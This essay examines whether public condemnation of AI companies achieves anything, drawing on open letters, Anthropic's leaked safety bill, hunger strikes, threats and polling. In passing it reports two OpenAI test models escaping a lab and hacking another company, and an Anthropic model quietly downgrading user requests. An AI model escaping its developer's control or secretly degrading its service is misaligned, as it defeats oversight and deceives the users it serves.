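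The claim that protest strengthens AI companies is hard to test, but investors' behaviour would give some indication. If alarming statements are good advertising, the companies should find it easier to raise money after them than after equally prominent news about, say, water use. The paper itself mentions places that have temporarily halted data centre construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. These cases suggest that opposition to something specific can succeed, though residents may have cared more about local electricity and water supplies than about AI. They also count against the idea that public anger about AI only helps the companies.

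The paper warns that special licences for advanced AI could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Siskind had considered the same possibility and disliked it as a "sort-of-libertarian", but was willing to accept it if the leading companies then had to work slowly and carefully. The two arguments include much the same prediction about the effect of regulation, but differ over how dangerous the technology is.

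### Disagreements about facts and about danger

Not everyone who expects a catastrophe favours stigma. In the 2023 post asking for less vilification of OpenAI, Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He is much more pessimistic than most opponents of stigma, so his disagreement with Miller is mainly about the effects of hostility.

A simple calculation shows when the level of danger matters. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and has probability *p* if development continues, while stopping development would give up benefits worth 10. A campaign to stigmatize developers has a 10% chance of stopping development, so its expected gain is 0.1 × (100*p* − 10), or 10*p* − 1. The alternative is to stay on good terms with the companies and help their staff reduce the risk by some fraction. For simplicity, suppose campaigners can't do both.

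If the staff can cut the risk by a fifth, cooperation gains 20*p*, which is more than stigma gains at any level of risk. If they can cut it by only a twentieth, cooperation gains 5*p*, and stigma is better once *p* is above 20%. Two people who both put the risk at 50% should therefore choose differently if only one of them thinks insiders are effective. People who agree that insiders achieve little may still disagree about stigma if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%.

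Studies of recruitment, public opinion and company decisions could narrow the first kind of disagreement, but would do little to narrow the second, which depends on what future AI systems will do and how well people can control them. The Anthropic researcher who favoured a moratorium had both kinds of doubt. In the argument with Miller, a researcher with the same job there estimated a 25% chance that the work was "a horrible mistake", but thought that on balance it made catastrophe less likely. Being called evil would not bear on that estimate as directly as evidence that safety-minded staff had failed to change any important decision at the company.

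## What public condemnation has done in AI disputes

When Miller and his critics began arguing about stigma, there were few cases of AI companies under public pressure. Since then there have been open letters, accusations, hunger strikes and marches, but it is hard to tell what any of them achieved. If somebody condemned a company every Monday, every decision the company made would come within a week of a condemnation, whether or not the condemnation influenced it. The evidence of influence is stronger when a company has just defended something, then agrees to change the part critics disliked and says it is responding to them.

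### Letters that blame nobody

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities signed at the start, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute counted over 15,000 signatures by the end of that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000.

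The statement accused no one, which probably made it easier to sign. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, among the first signatories. They would probably disagree about whom to condemn in the AI industry, and for what, but they could both support a ban.

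Signing took about a minute, so a signature is weak evidence of what the person would give up for the cause. The list was more useful for showing who else was worried. A legislator who had assumed that only one party worried about superintelligence could see from the names that people outside that party did too.

The companies carried on. The same institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023. That letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by their own employees.

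That statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

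*Pacing the Frontier* blames competition, saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories are in effect describing a stag hunt, in which everyone would slow down if they could count on the others to do the same. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, used another term from game theory when he said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need ways to coordinate.

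OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it, so the two companies' welcome is weak evidence that a polite appeal can win over a reluctant company. An Anthropic engineer also risks very little by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed, so a signature from someone at a company that had not endorsed the letter is slightly better evidence of conviction.

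Six weeks later, Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company and asked for a waiver from competition law so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk agreed too (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Granovetter's model would predict this if Altman had been waiting for someone else to go first.

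The letter may have helped, but only the timing connects it to these promises, and there were other causes. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits his resignation with starting the new interest in reform.

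The executives did not persuade the White House. Trump said that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, and later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). David Sacks, one of his advisers, replied that the companies didn't need anyone's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

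Sacks had a point about sincerity, because a company that asks for a law while racing ahead looks much like one that just wants credit for asking. But a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race because it expects that its rivals wouldn't stop if it did. Companies could answer Sacks by taking steps that they can take even if their rivals don't, as Amodei did when he promised to admit evaluators.

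### A charge of hypocrisy

Public Citizen, a US watchdog group, was harsher. In August 2026 it accused AI companies of warning the public about cyberattacks after blocking the regulations that might have helped, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

The watchdog risked little by making the accusation, since it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it watches. The accusation is also hard for the companies to answer, because changing how they lobby in future won't undo what they have already done, and starting to support regulation may make them look more hypocritical. A demand that they back a particular bill by a particular date would have given them a way to end the complaint.

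Onlookers might conclude from the charge that the danger is real and that the companies have behaved badly, which would help the case for regulation. They might instead decide that people who fought the rules can't believe their own warnings, and worry less. Sacks encourages the second conclusion when he calls the alarm about AI a political ploy. A group that wants more regulation could therefore help an official who wants less. Researchers could test which conclusion people draw by asking them how dangerous they think AI is before and after they read the accusation.

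Amodei and Altman made their promises two weeks after Public Citizen spoke, but its statement may not have been the reason. The companies had already endorsed the employees' letter in July, and the escaped models and the resignation were also putting pressure on them.

The letters gathered more visible support than the accusation, but comparing them isn't a fair test of whether blame puts people off, because the letters also had famous signatories and a different demand.

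### The leaked Anthropic bill

The clearest case of an AI company giving way to its critics began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. The bill would override some state laws on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

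Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credited the draft with better rules on company security but called it much weaker overall. Under the draft, model evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

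Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone.

Anthropic at first defended the bill. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, published a longer reply that went through the critics' objections one by one. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of it.

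| Objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|
| The bill overrides too much state law | Anthropic will rewrite this part, so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model |
| It makes a dangerous model too hard to block | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power; Anthropic will keep discussing it |
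| It sets the thresholds for harm too high | They came from California law, and it is probably time to re-evaluate them |

The criticism very probably produced the promise to rewrite the clause, or at least hastened it. The evidence goes beyond timing, because the company had defended the draft, critics attacked particular clauses, and Cimino said he was responding to the criticism. But he also described the draft as text for discussion, so members of Congress might have got the same clause changed in private. The promise doesn't show how good the new clause will be.

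Anthropic was unusually susceptible to public criticism because it depends on its reputation for caution more than most companies do. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company long seen as promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. Critics who objected to specific wording also showed Anthropic what would satisfy them. The findings on boycotts and on badly rated eBay users suggest that a company with less to lose from safety advocates' disapproval might have ignored its critics.

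The company conceded most on the issue where concessions were easiest. It made a firm promise about state law but offered only further discussion of the government's power to block its models, which matters more to its business. Governments shamed for abuses have often responded similarly, holding elections while torture continued.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thought Anthropic was making marginal changes without admitting that it had been wrong to circulate such a bill at all. His complaint was partly about what kind of company would do that, which rewriting a clause can't settle. Anthropic promised new wording to the critics who wanted it but gave much less to those who wanted an admission of fault. This fits the argument that a target needs a way to end the complaint, although an admission may also simply be a bigger request.

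Something similar had happened in June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a model that quietly downgraded certain requests, and within days of criticism said it would tell users when this happened. Again the complaint was specific and the remedy was easy. But these two successes don't show how often condemnation works, because journalists have a story when a company retreats after a backlash, while a company that ignores its critics may never make the news.

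### When the critics are the target

Safety advocates also face condemnation. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulations that would suit it. Amodei replied in a statement stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on. The same month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly defended the subpoenas his company had sent to nonprofit critics, including Encode. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, and Kwon said the groups' opposition had raised questions about who was funding them.

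Encode kept speaking out, and Calvin was among the loudest critics of Anthropic's bill a year later. Anthropic also kept asking for regulation. But these are the targets best able to withstand an attack. A small group that dropped a campaign for fear of legal bills would leave no public trace, much like companies that change course after a private warning. It would also be hard to say what had stopped the group, because a subpoena takes time and money to answer even when the sender explains it politely.

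In September 2026, Hallas reports, Sacks made a different kind of accusation, suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Someone who gives up a job at Anthropic makes a real sacrifice, so his warning is harder to dismiss than a signature. To discredit the warning, an opponent has to argue that the sacrifice was fake, for instance because somebody had arranged it in advance and would look after him. Onlookers can check such a claim by seeing where the person works a year later and who pays him.

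Opponents of regulation also have money. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of political funds set up to support AI-friendly candidates, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A legislator may stay silent because she worries more about that money than about being called alarmist, so it would be a mistake to attribute her silence to Sacks's rhetoric.

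### Hunger strikes and marches

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. They appealed directly to the AI companies, whereas climate activists who fast usually appeal to governments. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that you pressure a company by coming every day and "by actually being annoying".

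A hunger strike is a much more informative signal than a signature. Suppose a week without food lowers anyone's utility by 10 units. An activist who values stopping superintelligence at 1,000 units, and thinks his strike raises the chance of that by 2 percentage points, expects to gain 20, so he fasts. Someone who only wants publicity, and values it at 6, does not. But if the publicity were worth 12 to him, he would fast too, so the signal becomes less reliable as press coverage increases.

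At best, the strike shows that Trazzi believed what he said. It doesn't show that he was right, and DeepMind's managers could admire his determination and still disagree with him, or wait for him to stop. He seems to have been thinking mainly of onlookers. He thought most people already favoured regulation and campaigners needed to tell them they could do something about it. On that view, the strike was a way to coordinate people who agreed, and its success depends on what they did next.

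Far fewer people attend AI protests than sign statements about AI. PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. That is roughly one protester for every 170 signatures on the superintelligence statement, though most signatories probably lived too far away to attend. Elmore offers another explanation, that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". If so, turnout is a poor measure of how many people are worried, but politicians may still use it as one.

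*Go Mobilize* compares AI protests with the campaign against genetically modified crops and says that both received far more media coverage than their small numbers would suggest. It suggests that pressuring the companies directly is less promising, because AI developers respond less to short-term profits than biotechnology firms did. It also says that sudden events turned European opinion against modified crops, and that something similar might happen with AI. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 may have been such an event.

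On 18 September a small group marched to the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described the alarm as manufactured and mocked the props. The T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned the march and spent money on it, as is true of most marches. The charge would matter if the organisers had paid people to come, because attendance would then not be evidence of what the marchers believed. Such a charge is easy to make but takes time to disprove, since the organisers would have to show who came and why.

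Supporters can be just as careless about cause and effect. Facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, Robert Williams. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that activists rallied around his case and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019 and police arrested Williams in January 2020, so his case can't have caused that ban, though it may have influenced later ones elsewhere.

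Quieter methods have a mixed record too. Transformer credits advocates who worked inside government with helping to produce President Biden's 2023 order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Trump later cancelled the order. A policy won without public support can have nobody to defend it when the government changes.

### Threats and violence

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. By July 2026 the problem had grown enough for the Wall Street Journal to compile a list of threats against AI companies in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Living in Fear* (2026).

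Such a list can't show whether public condemnation made the threats more likely. A man who threatens an executive may have read that AI developers are evil, but he may also have lost his job or be mentally ill. Threats are rare enough that a few more after a campaign could easily be due to chance. Miller's critics still have reason to worry, because when a campaign tells a million people that someone is about to kill their children, its organizers can't control whether the message reaches people who might respond with violence.

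The threats also harm campaigners who had nothing to do with them. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, warned that such a movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Company leaders who fear for their staff may stop meeting any critics.

PauseAI's rules are better evidence that it opposes violence than a statement condemning violence, which is easy to issue and which a group would want to issue whether or not it meant it. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, including peaceful lawbreaking such as the sit-ins and roadblocks that suffragettes and civil rights campaigners used to attract attention. A group that was only pretending to be peaceful would be less willing to give up those tactics.

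### What the public thinks and what moves it

Surveys show broad support for regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of the British public would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute reported in autumn 2025, nearly 70% of voters, and the same share of Republicans, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. Both surveys predate the escaped models and the executives' calls to slow down, so opinion may have changed since.

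People can want oversight without condemning developers, so the polls give more support to campaigners who propose a law than to those who want to stigmatize the industry. Ipsos data mentioned by Transformer come closer to measuring blame, and show growing doubt worldwide that AI companies behave fairly and ethically.

Most activists who condemn AI companies talk about extinction, but message testing suggests that this is a poor way to recruit people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a summary of the same work, recommends focusing on risks to jobs and children.

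In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a larger trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The group had registered its plan in advance, so it could not have picked a convenient result afterwards. But the trial measured only what people said they would do, and it asked them shortly after they read the material. Leach and colleagues' petitions show that one kind of response can differ widely from another.

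Both tests compared messages on different topics, so they don't show whether blaming a company would make any of the messages more effective. An accusation might strengthen a message about children more than one about extinction, because parents can picture the victim. It might also add nothing, as in Skurka's study of soda companies.

Talking about jobs may bring in more people, but they may want something different from the organisers. A worker who joins to protect her job might be satisfied with a retraining scheme, while the organisers want to stop superintelligence. Leicht fears that such a coalition would make misguided demands. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US is less worried, because his group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they accept its proposals. That only works if the organisers tell recruits at the start that the group wants a pause.
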